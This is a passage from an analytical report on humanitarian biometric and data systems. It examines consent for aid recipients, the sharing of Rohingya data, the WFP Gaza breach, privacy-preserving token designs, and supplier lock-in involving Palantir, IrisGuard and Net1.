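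Refugees also report benefits. Under Mae La's old ration books, people queued for hours, then carried home about 25 kilos of rice, often for several kilometres. With the new system they can shop whenever they like and buy small amounts. Many still complain that they get less food, because prices have risen faster than their allowance. In Jordan, many Syrians who pay by iris scan find it convenient but few like it, according to The Star's *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?* (2022).

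However, face recognition did not shorten the queues in Mae La. The first version of the system, in 2019, used a magnetic card and a password, and the organisation running it added face scans in 2023 to address concerns about fraud and allow contactless payment during the pandemic. As in Andhra Pradesh, much of what people liked came from a more convenient way of paying rather than from the biometric check.

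Proof of identity is a benefit more closely tied to enrolment. Refugees without legal papers can use a biometric enrolment record as evidence of their status, and Sanz-Kimura says it can help them get health care, schooling and financial services. The record is also harder to lose than a paper card. Madianou and Hill conclude that it still can't replace a legal identity, because it shows that an agency has registered someone, not that a state recognises her rights.

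### Consent in exchange for food

Sanz-Kimura, drawing on research by Holloway, Al Masri and Yahia, sets out three conditions for consent. The person must:

1. know how the agency will use, protect and share her data
2. understand the risks
3. know that she can refuse without getting less aid.

Refugees at Mae La seem to have had no practical way to refuse or challenge biometric checks. Most of those whom Madianou and Hill asked said nobody had explained the systems. Some worried that the scanners might harm them but had no chance to ask, and nobody offered them another way to get food.

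Better explanations could meet the first two conditions but not the third. Science for the People's *IrisGuard, the World Food Programme, and the UN Refugee Agency* quotes WFP's warning that refusing to give required information "may make it impossible for WFP to provide assistance". Madianou describes biometric data as the currency that refugees use to get food. UNHCR trains its staff to explain the consequences of refusal to people who hesitate, but not to offer them a different form of registration. Agencies commonly take the scans during the registration interview or straight afterwards, according to Caribou's *User journey through humanitarian identification systems*, so people have little time to think or ask anyone else.

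Recipients rarely refuse openly, and those who do can lose aid. The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025) reports that about 400 Rohingya families in Bangladesh lost their rations after refusing to give biometrics. A high enrolment rate is therefore very weak evidence of consent.

An agency can make consent possible by offering another route to the same aid. In Ukraine, aid organisations ran one of the largest recent cash operations without requiring biometrics. They accepted passports, driving licences and tax numbers, and people could choose from three methods, including UNHCR's digital payment scheme. Siad thinks this was an exception, since Ukrainians already had documents, many felt able to say no, and their government and local organisations argued against biometrics. Refugees without passports would need some other alternative to biometrics, but the card and password used in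 Mae La and the paper list used in Andhra Pradesh suggest that one is often practical.

The strongest defence of compulsory enrolment is fairness to other recipients, which does not depend on consent. A UNHCR officer in Kakuma argued that anyone who claims food with another person's card is robbing other refugees. If an agency has a fixed amount of food, one family's second ration may leave another family with none. An easy opt-out would also appeal most to people with two cards. Governments make taxpayers identify themselves without asking for consent, and an agency might claim the same authority to divide scarce aid fairly. UNHCR made a related argument in 2025, saying that shrinking funds made safeguards against diversion critical (Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list*).

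Sanz-Kimura reports that agencies are moving from consent to other legal grounds, which let them collect data if they handle it carefully and use it only for stated purposes in the person's interest. Relying on these grounds is more honest than treating a hungry person's signature as a free choice, but it requires the agency to show that the checks are necessary.

Tsui and Shaughnessy argue that fraud is a bigger problem in the supply chain than among recipients, and a scan at the shop can't detect food stolen from the warehouse. But the Indian smartcards did reduce theft by officials, because each payment required a particular worker's fingerprint. Kakuma's 21 percent drop also suggests that many people there were collecting rations for others. Biometrics can therefore catch real misuse in some programmes, but an agency would have to measure the problem in its own.

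The defence also supports some checks better than others. An agency can check for duplicate registrations by comparing fingerprints once, at enrolment. Monthly scans also show who has left the camp, so the agency needs a separate reason for them. Fairness between families does not obviously provide one when the absent man's ration is feeding his mother.

### Where a complaint goes

If people can't refuse a check, they need a quick way to challenge a mistake. Tsui and Shaughnessy find few routes to redress and say that people harmed by biometric systems have not managed to hold anyone accountable. Complaint lines could be one route, but an internal audit by WFP (2026) found serious problems with the one in Chad, where the agency helped 3.2 million people in 2025.

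The auditors rang the hotline three times in February 2026, and it failed each time. About 37 percent of complaints had come through the call centre the year before. Local staff had repeatedly noted the fault in their monthly reports and set up two mobile numbers instead, but the auditors couldn't establish whether these worked well. Only three of the centre's five staff were at work, and the office had no plan for covering absences.

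When complaints did arrive, staff sent fraud allegations to management instead of the officers responsible for them, and passed some food-safety concerns to the wrong people. The office was following instructions from January 2024 that WFP had since updated twice. Misrouting matters especially when a complaint is about a local manager or partner, because the allegation may reach someone with a reason to suppress it.

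WFP's office in Chad logged 2,851 cases in 2025, or roughly one for every 1,100 people it helped. As in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan, a low number of complaints does not show that people were satisfied. The audit checked how staff received and passed on complaints, but did not report how many people got a missing ration or a corrected record as a result.

The same audit shows that WFP does not always think biometrics are worthwhile. WFP checked refugees' biometrics as well as their refugee and ration cards, but did not require a scan or a PIN from local residents who received short-term aid. Many residents could not read well enough to use a PIN safely, reliable identity cards were scarce, and the office wanted to avoid the cost and intrusion of biometrics for a brief programme.

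The auditors treated this as a high-priority weakness because anyone holding a resident's card might be able to collect the aid. WFP's records listed 184,000 printed cards as undistributed, although staff may have given some to recipients without recording it. The auditors warned of fraud but did not report any. Where scans and PINs were impractical, they told the office to find better ways to confirm at the distribution site that the right people had received aid, and they did not demand fingerprints from everyone.

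Even recipients who pass the fingerprint check can get the wrong ration. UNHCR kept the list of refugees, and WFP was supposed to tell it about births, deaths and absences that staff noticed at distributions, but did not do so consistently. A mother could therefore get too little food because the list did not include her new baby.

WFP agreed to repair the hotline, correct its procedures and arrange cover for absent staff by the end of December 2026. These changes should help more complaints reach the right office, but they don't give hotline operators the authority to release food to someone whose scan has failed. The clerk with a paper list in Andhra Pradesh could do that on the same day.

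## Where recipients' data go after collection

If a recipient's fingerprint scan fails, a clerk with a paper list can still give her food, but her fingerprint stays in the database afterwards. The aid agency may share that record with a government, an army may capture the computer that holds it, or a thief may copy it. The agency can refuse to share the record, but it can only prepare for capture or theft, by collecting less data or not keeping the record.

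### The Rohingya lists

More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom Myanmar denies citizenship, have fled to Bangladesh since 2016. In June 2018 UNHCR and Bangladesh's government began jointly registering them. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and asked about each family and its home village. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services.

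Bangladesh also wanted the data so it could send refugees back to Myanmar. The two countries had agreed on a return procedure in 2017, and Myanmar wanted to check first that each person had lived there. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar between 2018 and 2021, with biometric and other data for each person. From 2019 the lists used details from the joint registration, including images of thumbprints. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return.

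Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said that UNHCR staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned Myanmar. One man later saw on his receipt that somebody had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man who remembered being asked said he had not dared to refuse because he needed the card. Later, 21 of the 24 learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 hid in other camps for fear of being sent back. When Human Rights Watch published its findings, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return, though it had forced Rohingya back in the 1970s and 1990s.

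UNHCR replied the same day in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), saying that staff had asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's answer at least twice, and given the same help to those who refused. UNHCR also had a serious reason for the exercise, because most Rohingya have no papers to prove that they come from Myanmar, and a record that Myanmar accepts could help them go home if it ever becomes safe.

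The 24 refugees were not a representative sample, since Myanmar had cleared nearly all of them. UNHCR could have settled part of the dispute by publishing the number who refused, but it told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority had agreed. The 830,000 names are about 94 percent of the 880,000 refugees UNHCR counted in 2021, although some early lists came from a previous registration. Refugees had protested in November 2018, partly because they feared that Myanmar would get their data. It seems more likely that few refugees knew they could refuse than that nearly all were happy to share.

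Later research supports the refugees' account, with a reservation. Hossain, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *The ejajot of Rohingya refugees in the age of digital humanitarianism*, held seven focus groups and worked with refugee volunteers who interviewed 12 more people. *Ejajot* is a Rohingya word for the permission a person gives once she is satisfied with whoever is asking. None of the refugees felt the agencies had obtained it. Many said officials had informally warned people who held back that they would lose their rations. Yet the researchers had the impression that the lack of consent was not a pressing concern for the refugees, and wondered whether Human Rights Watch had set too strict a standard for an emergency on this scale.

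Myanmar is still using the lists of Rohingya refugees that Bangladesh sent it. *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh* (ARY News, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Myanmar's military-backed government had verified nearly 309,000 people in the camps as former residents, about seven times the number verified by 2021. Bangladesh had sent most of the names before Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021.

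### From refugee cards to voter rolls

Bangladesh's Election Commission also wanted the same records, so that it could stop refugees from registering as voters. In March 2025 an official announced that UNHCR had agreed to give it access, according to DigiBanglaTech's *UNHCR Grants Election Commission Access to Rohingya Biometric Database* (2025). *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025) reports that the commission was still waiting five months later, so UNHCR could at least delay access.

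UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* sets out a wider arrangement for 2026. At least seven government bodies, including the Election Commission, the passport department and the telecoms regulator, will be able to read refugees' data through a new database. Refugees should benefit, since the government plans to let them buy SIM cards legally. But UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* warns that opting out "may lead to deregistration" and the loss of assistance.

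This is function creep, because a card that staff presented as a way to get aid now helps to police elections and passports. The government has a legitimate interest in both. UNHCR says that the data are not meant to go to Myanmar unless return is safe and the refugee has chosen it, and that Bangladesh has given assurances. Seven offices and every later government will have to keep those assurances.

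Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* reports that Bangladesh's government has connected the Rohingya refugee database to the national identity server, which now compares fingerprints automatically. The comparison also flags Bangladeshis. About 500 Bengali families live around two of the camps, and at least 420 of them are in the refugee database, in some cases because they once registered for relief. Some Somali Kenyans lost access to identity cards in the same way.

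The anthropologist Elliott Prasse-Freeman, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Rethinking Digital Humanitarianism in Rohingya Refugee Camps*, observed that refugees expected registration to stop them from passing as Bangladeshis and living outside the camps. This restriction benefits the government but is the system's main drawback for a family trying to leave a camp.

Sharing the data has also made later registration harder. Biometric Update links the 2021 revelations to the families who refused new scans in 2025 and lost their rations. UNHCR said it had identified no particular protection risks from suspending their aid and they could still get health care. But a refugee quoted in The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) said clinics had turned people away when they showed their old documents.

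### What the Taliban inherited

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they also took over computer systems that the United States and other donors had paid for. Much of the alarm at the time was about handheld scanners that American soldiers had used to record fingerprints, irises and faces. The Intercept reported within days that the Taliban had seized some of the scanners.

A payroll database was probably more dangerous. MIT Technology Review reported that it held records on about half a million members of the Afghan army and police, with at least 40 pieces of information about each, including the names of relatives and of the two tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit. Officials had introduced the system to stop commanders from collecting the wages of soldiers who did not exist, a fraud much like the one that Andhra Pradesh's smartcards reduced. The Taliban could use the same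 records to identify people who had fought against them and find their families.

In March 2022 Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Taliban controlled several systems with biometric data, home addresses and relatives' names. It also had some evidence that they had used such data. A former commander said that the Taliban had scanned his fingerprints and irises while they held him.

The larger fear was that the Taliban would use the databases to hunt people down, but nobody has shown that they did so systematically. The UN mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by mid-2023, but the killers could also have identified their victims through neighbours, informers or paper files. The main American biometric database was in the United States, and a captured scanner held only the records loaded onto it. In 2022, however, German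 security researchers bought a used American scanner on eBay and found unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

None of these systems was mainly for aid, so the case is weak evidence of how well aid agencies protect their records. It does show how quickly control of a database can change. Afghanistan's government lost power within days, and a legal limit on reuse depends on a government that respects it.

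### The breach in Gaza

The May 2026 attack on WFP hit a programme that many families depended on for food. WFP's self-registration application let displaced people in Gaza sign up for food and cash without waiting for an interviewer. More than 2 million people, almost the entire population of Gaza, had used it. According to Access Now, the application asked for dates of birth, the names and identity numbers of relatives, pregnancies and disabilities, and how often a family had moved since October 2023. WFP urged people to update their entries whenever they moved.

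WFP said the attackers had reached the names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations of about 600,000 households. Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* reports that the locations included neighbourhoods. WFP did not list fingerprints among the exposed data. Israel already controls the Palestinian population registry, so its army would learn little from names and identity numbers alone. It would learn much more from a phone number and a recent address, which would be just as useful to an armed group or a swindler.

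An anonymous whistleblower told Goldberg and Loy, reporting for the news service The New Humanitarian, that an outside expert had warned WFP's complaints channel on 12 May about weaknesses in the application. Staff in Palestine passed the warning to headquarters in Rome, where the cybersecurity team replied on 14 May that it had fixed the problem. The attackers got in that day, and WFP noticed a day or two later. WFP confirmed the date of the attack but would not answer other questions about the timeline, so the rest of this account depends on the whistleblower alone.

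A 2017 audit found that WFP needed major improvement in how it protected recipients' data. Another audit, in 2022, found that its Palestine office had not assessed or reduced the risks of collecting personal data, because it lacked technical staff.

On 31 May, WFP notified the people affected in a Telegram message. *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), a statement by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, compares the 17 days this took with a 72-hour benchmark. In European law, the 72-hour limit applies to notifying a regulator, while the people affected must be told "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high. Seventeen days is hard to defend by either standard when the stolen data include where a family is sheltering.

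WFP stressed that the attack had not affected SCOPE, its main recipient database, which held 63.8 million identities in 2021. This matters a great deal to recipients in other countries, but it does little to reassure people in Gaza, where the smaller application already covered nearly everyone.

By mid-June WFP had said it knew of no "misuse or exploitation" of the data. This is weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and whoever has the copy can wait before using it. WFP had not publicly named the attacker or explained how the attack worked.

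A party to a war can also get such records by requiring aid organisations to hand them over, without stealing them. Israel has required aid organisations to provide personal data about their workers as a condition of operating in Gaza and the West Bank, and its Supreme Court upheld the rule six days after the attack. According to 7amleh, Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam had refused to comply because they thought giving the data to a party to the conflict would endanger lives.

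The closest precedent is a 2022 attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which exposed records of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons, detainees and families separated by war. Nhando writes that the intruders used an unpatched flaw in a login tool and stayed inside for over two months before anyone noticed. The ICRC took much longer than WFP to discover its breach, but it announced the attack within days of finding it. It also had to take offline a service that was reuniting about 12 people a day with their families.

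### One large database or many small ones

Both attacks were so damaging because, in each case, one system held so many people's records. Suppose an agency can keep 600,000 households' records on one well-guarded server, with a 1 percent chance of a break-in each year, or divide them equally among 100 district offices, each with a 5 percent chance. The central server would expose 6,000 households a year on average (1 percent of 600,000). The district offices would expose 30,000, because about five of them would lose 6,000 households' records each, so the central server looks five times safer.

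But an average doesn't show the worst case, in which one successful attack on the central server exposes everybody. Thieves would have to break into all 100 offices to get the same list. A complete list is also more useful to an enemy than its parts, because he can search it for every member of one clan or everyone who arrived in a neighbourhood last week. A single court order can force its release, a single corrupt administrator can leak it, and a contractor such as Palantir may need access to all of it.

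Records spread across many organisations can still be insecure. WFP (2023) audited how data were handled by its partner organisations, 977 of which helped it reach 105 million people in 2021. The partners used a mixture of WFP's own system, local databases, spreadsheets and paper, and many of the 16 the auditors sampled had no security or privacy policy. An agency that replaced its central database with spreadsheets held by such partners might well make theft more likely.

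Biometric data increase the risk further because their owner can't replace them. If somebody steals Safi's PIN, the ministry can issue a new one, but she can't change her fingerprints. An agency can scramble its templates with a secret key and, after a theft, scramble them again with another key. That protects the payment system, but it doesn't protect Safi from someone who has the original scan. A persecutor with the stolen file could put her finger on a reader at a checkpoint, search for a match and learn her name, as easily in 30 years as today.

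### Leaving the fingerprint on the card

The ICRC's 2019 biometrics policy avoids this risk in aid distribution. Staff may put a recipient's fingerprint on a card that she keeps, but the ICRC does not keep a copy. At a distribution, a scanner compares her finger with the card. She can withdraw her data by destroying the card, and if a government demands everyone's fingerprints, the ICRC has none to hand over. The policy allows the ICRC to keep biometric data for certain other work, such as identifying the remains of missing people.

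A card that works only for its owner doesn't stop her from collecting aid twice, and an agency that records her name at every visit still builds up a history of her movements. Boya Wang, Wouter Lueks and colleagues, a group that included researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and ICRC staff, dealt with both problems in *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (2023). Their system uses a token, either a smartcard or a phone.

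At registration, staff check that Safi's household qualifies and load its entitlement, say 20 kilos of rice a month, onto her token together with a secret key. The key never leaves the token. When she comes for food, the token proves that the agency issued it and computes a tag:

tag = F(secret key, month)

Anyone with the key can compute the function F, but nobody can reverse it without the key. If Safi comes twice in May, her token gives the same tag both times and the station refuses the second claim. Her June tag looks unrelated to her May tag, so the agency can't connect her June visit to her May ones. Its records contain meaningless numbers and no names.

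Donors still want to know that the rice went to people who were entitled to it. The token therefore also produces a commitment, a number that locks in the entitlement without revealing it. A common form is C = gᵉhʳ, where e is the entitlement, r is a random number, and g and h are public. Multiplying commitments adds up what is inside them:

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(e₁+e₂+e₃) × h^(r₁+r₂+r₃)

If three households are entitled to 10, 20 and 15 kilos, the station tells the auditor that it gave out 45 kilos and reports the sum of the random numbers. The auditor checks that the product matches both totals. A dishonest manager who claims 60 kilos will fail the check. The auditor never learns what any one household received.

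A thief who copied the station's records would get tags and commitments, which would not tell him where Safi lives. The design does not hide her from someone who watches the queue. Staff also see her details at registration, so the protection depends on staff not keeping a separate copy. Cards cost money, and staff have to cancel and replace lost ones.

The most serious drawback is that the agency has no fingerprints to compare, so it can't easily tell whether someone has registered twice under different names. It has to rely on local leaders or documents, as UNHCR did before it began scanning Afghans' irises in 2002. Kasra EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, again with the ICRC, proposed a solution in *Janus* (2024). Their system compares a new scan with earlier ones while keeping them all in protected form, and shows staff only whether the person is already registered. With the card alone,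 recipients didn't have to trust anyone with their fingerprints. But *Janus* requires biometric data to be stored again, so they have to trust the cryptography or the organisations that operate it.

The ICRC's policy is in force, but the two technical papers describe laboratory tests of prototypes and report no results from a real distribution. It is still uncertain how dust, dead batteries and thousands of lost cards would affect the use of tokens. The tokens would also not have prevented the 2022 breach, because to find a missing son, the ICRC has to compare his mother's request in one country with a detainee's record in another, and it can't do that if the data are stored only on cards that people carry.

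### What privacy does to the choice of recipients

Even if nobody steals the database, news of a grant can reveal that its recipient is poor, as the researchers in Togo pointed out. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) studied the downsides of limiting such leaks with differential privacy, which adds random noise.

A programme has to use data on Safi's poverty to decide whether to pay her. Jacobsen and Kohli therefore let her data affect that decision as much as necessary, but require that they hardly change the decisions about everyone else. The programme tells each person her result privately. Even if all Safi's neighbours shared their results, they could learn very little about her.

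One method for protecting recipients' privacy ranks people by welfare, adds noise to the count of people below each possible cut-off, and then sets the cut-off slightly low so that the noise doesn't push the programme over budget. Suppose there is money for 2,000 grants and the noise calls for a margin of 50. The programme pays 1,950 people, and 2.5 percent of the grants go unused. With the same margin and money for only 100 grants, half would go unused. Protecting privacy this way can therefore exclude a much larger share of recipients in a small programme than in a large one.

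Jacobsen and Kohli also compared choosing individuals with paying everybody in the poorest villages, which requires much less personal information. The strength of the privacy protection made little difference to which was better. Paying whole villages was better when the budget was small, data were expensive, most people were poor, villages differed greatly and individual poverty was hard to predict. Several of these conditions are common where aid agencies work. In such places a ministry might give up individual scores for efficiency alone, which would also give recipients more privacy.

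These are mathematical results from a simple model, in which a grant helps every poor person by the same amount, and nobody has yet shown that they hold in a real programme. They also concern only what the choice of recipients reveals. In the Bangladesh phone study, the operators kept the raw call records on their own premises. But a ministry that used Jacobsen and Kohli's method on an ordinary registry would still have every household's answers on its server, and a thief who broke in could copy the exact answers.

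## Whether technology suppliers gain a lasting hold

Even a ministry that owns its registry may face vendor lock-in, meaning it depends on one supplier because leaving would cost too much or stop the service. If critics are right that only a few organisations can handle the data that aid relies on, lock-in should be common.

### What makes a supplier hard to replace

Suppose the contractor that enrolled Safi holds fingerprint templates for 2 million people in its own format. If the ministry also kept the original scans, a new company could turn them into new templates fairly quickly. If the ministry kept only the templates, it would have to fingerprint all 2 million people again, which would cost $3 million at $1.50 per person.

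A ministry can also become tied to a supplier because staff who have spent five years on one company's software may not know how to run anything else. Connections to other systems can have the same effect. If the registry sends lists to a phone company, a complaints line and the finance ministry, engineers have to rebuild and test each connection before a new system can pay anyone. If the contract has no exit terms, the old supplier may not have to hand over the data in a readable form, help its successor or delete its own copies.

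The cost of leaving gives the existing supplier room to raise its price. If leaving costs S and the next contract lasts T years, switching saves money only if a rival is cheaper by more than S/T a year. For a $3 million cost and a five-year contract, the threshold is $600,000 a year. If a rival would do the work for $2 million a year, the existing supplier can charge nearly $2.6 million a year and keep the contract.

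A contract renewal is weak evidence of lock-in, because satisfied customers also renew. A failed attempt to switch suppliers, or a tender that only the existing supplier could win, is much stronger evidence. An agency could show that it was free to switch by running a copy of its records on another company's system, even in a trial.

### WFP and Palantir

WFP turned to Palantir because its own systems were, by its own description, fragmented. Staff had built them separately and could not combine their data. The pilot began in 2017. According to Common Dreams' *Breathtaking and Terrifying* (2019), it used a Palantir application that combined data on nutritional values, sourcing locations, delivery times and food costs. A planner could then compare buying maize nearby with shipping it from abroad. The rights group Privacy International records in *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide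 data analytics* that WFP credited the pilot with saving $30 million.

In February 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP) and Palantir announced a five-year partnership. WFP planned to use Foundry, Palantir's data platform, to connect data from across the agency and deliver food and cash more cheaply. Staff used Foundry to build DOTS, the Digital Operations and Transformation System. WFP says DOTS helped staff find information and anticipate problems when the pandemic closed transport routes. DOTS now covers most of the agency's logistics.

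Reports value the 2019 agreement between WFP and Palantir at $45 million, but WFP seems to have paid for only a small part of what it used. The Global Digital Justice Forum, which published the open letter urging WFP to drop Palantir, describes the agreement as "pro bono" and found only $2.5 million in related contracts between 2017 and 2024. This arrangement is attractive to an agency that is short of money, but if Palantir began charging the full $9 million a year, WFP would have to find the money or take apart a system that its food deliveries depend on.

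Critics objected to WFP's partnership with Palantir from the start. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re: Palantir Agreement* (2019) warned that it could damage WFP's reputation and the rights of the people WFP serves. The letter had 65 signatories, according to Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal*. A week after the partnership was announced, Raymond, Walker McDonald and Chandran (2019) argued in *The WFP and Palantir controversy should be a wake-up call* that aid agencies lacked the policies and staff to govern such deals.

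Robert Kirkpatrick, then director of the UN's Global Pulse, wanted a public debate about where to draw the line between "misuse and missed use", according to Devex's *For humanitarian orgs, a fine line between data misuse and missed use*. By missed use he meant the harm an agency does by not using useful data. If better planning really saved $30 million, refusing Palantir's software would also have harmed hungry people.

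The partnership continued despite these objections. Martin and Tsui, in *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, take this as a sign that public criticism cannot stop such arrangements. They may be right about criticism, but the partnership's survival is weak evidence on whether WFP could leave, because there is no sign that it wanted to.

### The audit and the renewal

The best evidence on that question comes from WFP's own auditors. The Global Digital Justice Forum quotes a leaked internal audit from August 2025 that gave "high priority" to failures in privacy and risk management. The auditors found that WFP had not adequately addressed key privacy concerns about DOTS since the partnership began. They also found no "clearly defined exit strategy".

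This means that WFP had not worked out how to leave, though leaving may still be possible. Without a plan, even WFP's own managers can only guess whether replacing DOTS would take six months or six years, so they would negotiate with Palantir without knowing what would happen if they refused its terms.

WFP's public account is milder. Its *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) lists a 2025 audit of data platforms that is probably the leaked one, because it also deals with DOTS and privacy. WFP agreed to 13 actions, four of them high priority. The overall rating was "some improvement needed", the second best of four ratings and the one given to 21 of the 26 audits rated that year. The report's summary of the audit mentions a need to improve the governance of DOTS but not the missing exit strategy.

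The Inspector General also describes an agency with fewer people to supervise its suppliers. WFP removed its regional data protection leads in a 2025 restructuring. The Inspector General's office cut its own budget by 8.6 percent and froze 11 posts. It now expects to audit even high-risk operations only about once every three years.

Meanwhile WFP was recruiting people to extend the platform. Its job advertisement *DOTS (Foundry) Product Manager* lists planning activities with Palantir among the duties. In another advertisement, WFP said it was "investing heavily" in Foundry. These staff help WFP run the system without relying entirely on Palantir's engineers, but their experience is of little use on a rival's software.

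In 2026 WFP reportedly renewed the contract for five years. The Global Digital Justice Forum dates the renewal to July, which is probably too early, and in October it wrote only that WFP had "reportedly" renewed. On 10 August Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, described WFP as still preparing to renew. Tech for Bad's petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), published the next day, cites an investigation by Jessica Le Masurier for France 24 and PassBlue. That investigation, published on 7 August, found that the two sides were finalising the contract and would sign it that month. August seems more likely, if the two sides kept to that timetable.

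A renewal is a good moment to add exit terms, because the supplier still wants a signature. WFP's contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it added any. This now matters to other agencies too, because WFP is preparing to lead a reform of supply chains across the UN. Tech for Bad, which campaigns against ties between aid agencies and technology companies, warned in a June report on the partnership that WFP's partners may have their data added to Foundry without their informed consent, according to Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*. Each new connection to another organisation would also have to be rebuilt if WFP left Foundry.

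### Whether recipients' data reach the software

WFP says that Palantir's software does not handle recipients' personal data. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs its food security analysis, told a UN committee that "there's no beneficiary information transiting through that software". Management repeated the assurance in a letter to all staff.

Tech for Bad doubts Bauer's statement because WFP's own documents list DOTS among the applications used with SCOPE, the agency's recipient database, for "data reconciliation". That wording is compatible with the statement. If a warehouse sends 10,000 bags of flour to a camp and SCOPE records that families collected 9,700, DOTS needs only those two totals to show that 300 bags are missing. But an office could also reconcile its stock by uploading a list of the families, in which case Bauer would be wrong.

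Privacy International says that the data cover recipients "in aggregate form", which fits the first version. But the Inspector General found that WFP had been adding a function to SCOPE that tracks food from the warehouse to the recipient, without defining standard requirements for reconciliation or the minimum data involved. By mid-2025 the function was fully introduced in Ethiopia and being introduced in 17 other country offices. Offices could therefore be using it differently, and a general assurance from headquarters would be hard to verify.

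Aggregate data can be dangerous too, because a table of convoy routes, roadblocks and deliveries could help an army cut off a town's food without naming anyone in it. Campaigners fear that such data might reach Palantir's military customers, but their open letter says there is "no proof that this has occurred". They also cite a 2020 legal audit that reportedly found contract language letting Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement", and infer that WFP's data could help to train commercial products. Nobody has shown that Palantir used the data this way, or that its software was connected to the Gaza breach, which WFP says was unrelated.

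WFP could resolve much of this dispute, without identifying any recipient or convoy, by publishing the contract and a list of the data fields that enter DOTS.

### Iris payments in Jordan

Unlike Palantir, IrisGuard makes technology that scans recipients' irises. The British company supplied the cameras and software for the iris payments in the Zaatari refugee camp. It had already sold iris recognition to border authorities in the United Arab Emirates and to a Jordanian bank, so it did not develop the basic technology on refugees. UNHCR then used the bank's cash machines to pay Syrians living in Jordanian towns. In 2016 WFP extended the system to supermarkets in the camps.

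IrisGuard gained tens of thousands of regular users in the Zaatari refugee camp without having to persuade them, because UNHCR had already scanned the refugees' irises and they needed to pass an iris check to spend their food money. The company could then show banks and governments a system that worked every day, with two UN agencies as references. This was a commercial benefit, although it is hard to say how many later sales resulted.

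IrisGuard's hold over the agencies is probably weaker than its hold over the shoppers. UNHCR keeps the iris database and has a separate global biometric system that Accenture built. If UNHCR had to rescan 500,000 people at five minutes each, 50 operators would need about 104 working days. Staff could spread the scans over a year of ordinary appointments, because refugees in Jordan already visit UNHCR regularly to renew their documents.

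WFP also showed that it could replace another company in the same chain, the bank that at first held an account for each refugee and charged for the transactions. In 2017 WFP began testing Building Blocks, its own blockchain ledger (a shared record that several parties can check). The ledger tracked each refugee's balance, and WFP paid the shops in bulk. WFP reported a 98 percent fall in bank fees. Refugees still looked into the same cameras, so WFP depended less on the bank but just as much on IrisGuard.

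### South Africa's invalid contract

South Africa's government could not replace a supplier for years, even though the country is middle-income and has strong courts and a large welfare budget. In 2012 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) hired Cash Paymaster Services, a subsidiary of the technology company Net1, to pay social grants for five years. About 10 million people collected pensions, disability grants and child support through the company. It recorded their fingerprints, issued bank cards and charged the agency 16.44 rand a month for each recipient.

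A losing bidder, AllPay, went to court, and in November 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that SASSA had awarded the contract unlawfully. One fault was that SASSA had first described fingerprint checks at every payment as a preference, then issued an unclear notice that seemed to make them compulsory. AllPay could not offer them, so the biometric requirement left Cash Paymaster Services without a competitor before any contract was signed.

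The judges suspended their ruling because millions of people might have missed their grants if the contract had stopped, and in 2014 they ordered a new tender. SASSA received bids, rejected them all in 2015 and promised to take over the payments itself by April 2017. It failed to prepare and told the court so only weeks before the deadline. The judges ordered Cash Paymaster Services to continue for a year on the same terms, and later allowed six more months for people who collected cash. The company stopped in September 2018, almost five years after the court found its contract invalid.

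This is a much clearer case of lock-in than WFP's work with Palantir, because the customer had a legal duty to find a replacement and could not find one in time. But the government caused much of the problem. After an inquiry, the Constitutional Court ordered Bathabile Dlamini, the minister responsible, to pay a fifth of the legal costs personally. A better-run agency might have left the supplier in 2015 or 2017.

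During the contract, other Net1 companies sold loans, funeral insurance, airtime and electricity to grant recipients. For example, a woman with a pension of 1,500 rand who owed 250 for a loan, 60 for insurance and 90 for airtime would have 1,100 left when she reached the cash machine. A lender that collects repayments as the grant arrives faces little risk of default. The geographer Erin Torkelson argued in 2020 that Net1 had in effect turned the grants into collateral for debt.

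Black Sash, a South African human rights organisation, campaigned for people who said they had never agreed to the deductions. Net1 replied that its customers had authorised them and had as much right to borrow as anyone else. In 2017 a High Court judge accepted that the grant regulations did not forbid such deductions. Some recipients had few other places to borrow. The World Bank's private investment arm had bought a stake in Net1 in 2016, hoping to extend financial services to more people. But recipients who had not agreed to a purchase could still have to travel to dispute it.

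When the Constitutional Court extended the contract in 2017, it required SASSA and Cash Paymaster Services to use recipients' personal data only for paying grants. It also barred the company from inviting recipients to "opt in" to marketing. These terms protected recipients' data for the rest of the contract, but they could not undo sales Net1 had already made. Many recipients had also moved their grants into accounts offered by another part of Net1, and could keep those accounts after Cash Paymaster Services left.

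### Who could leave, and at what cost

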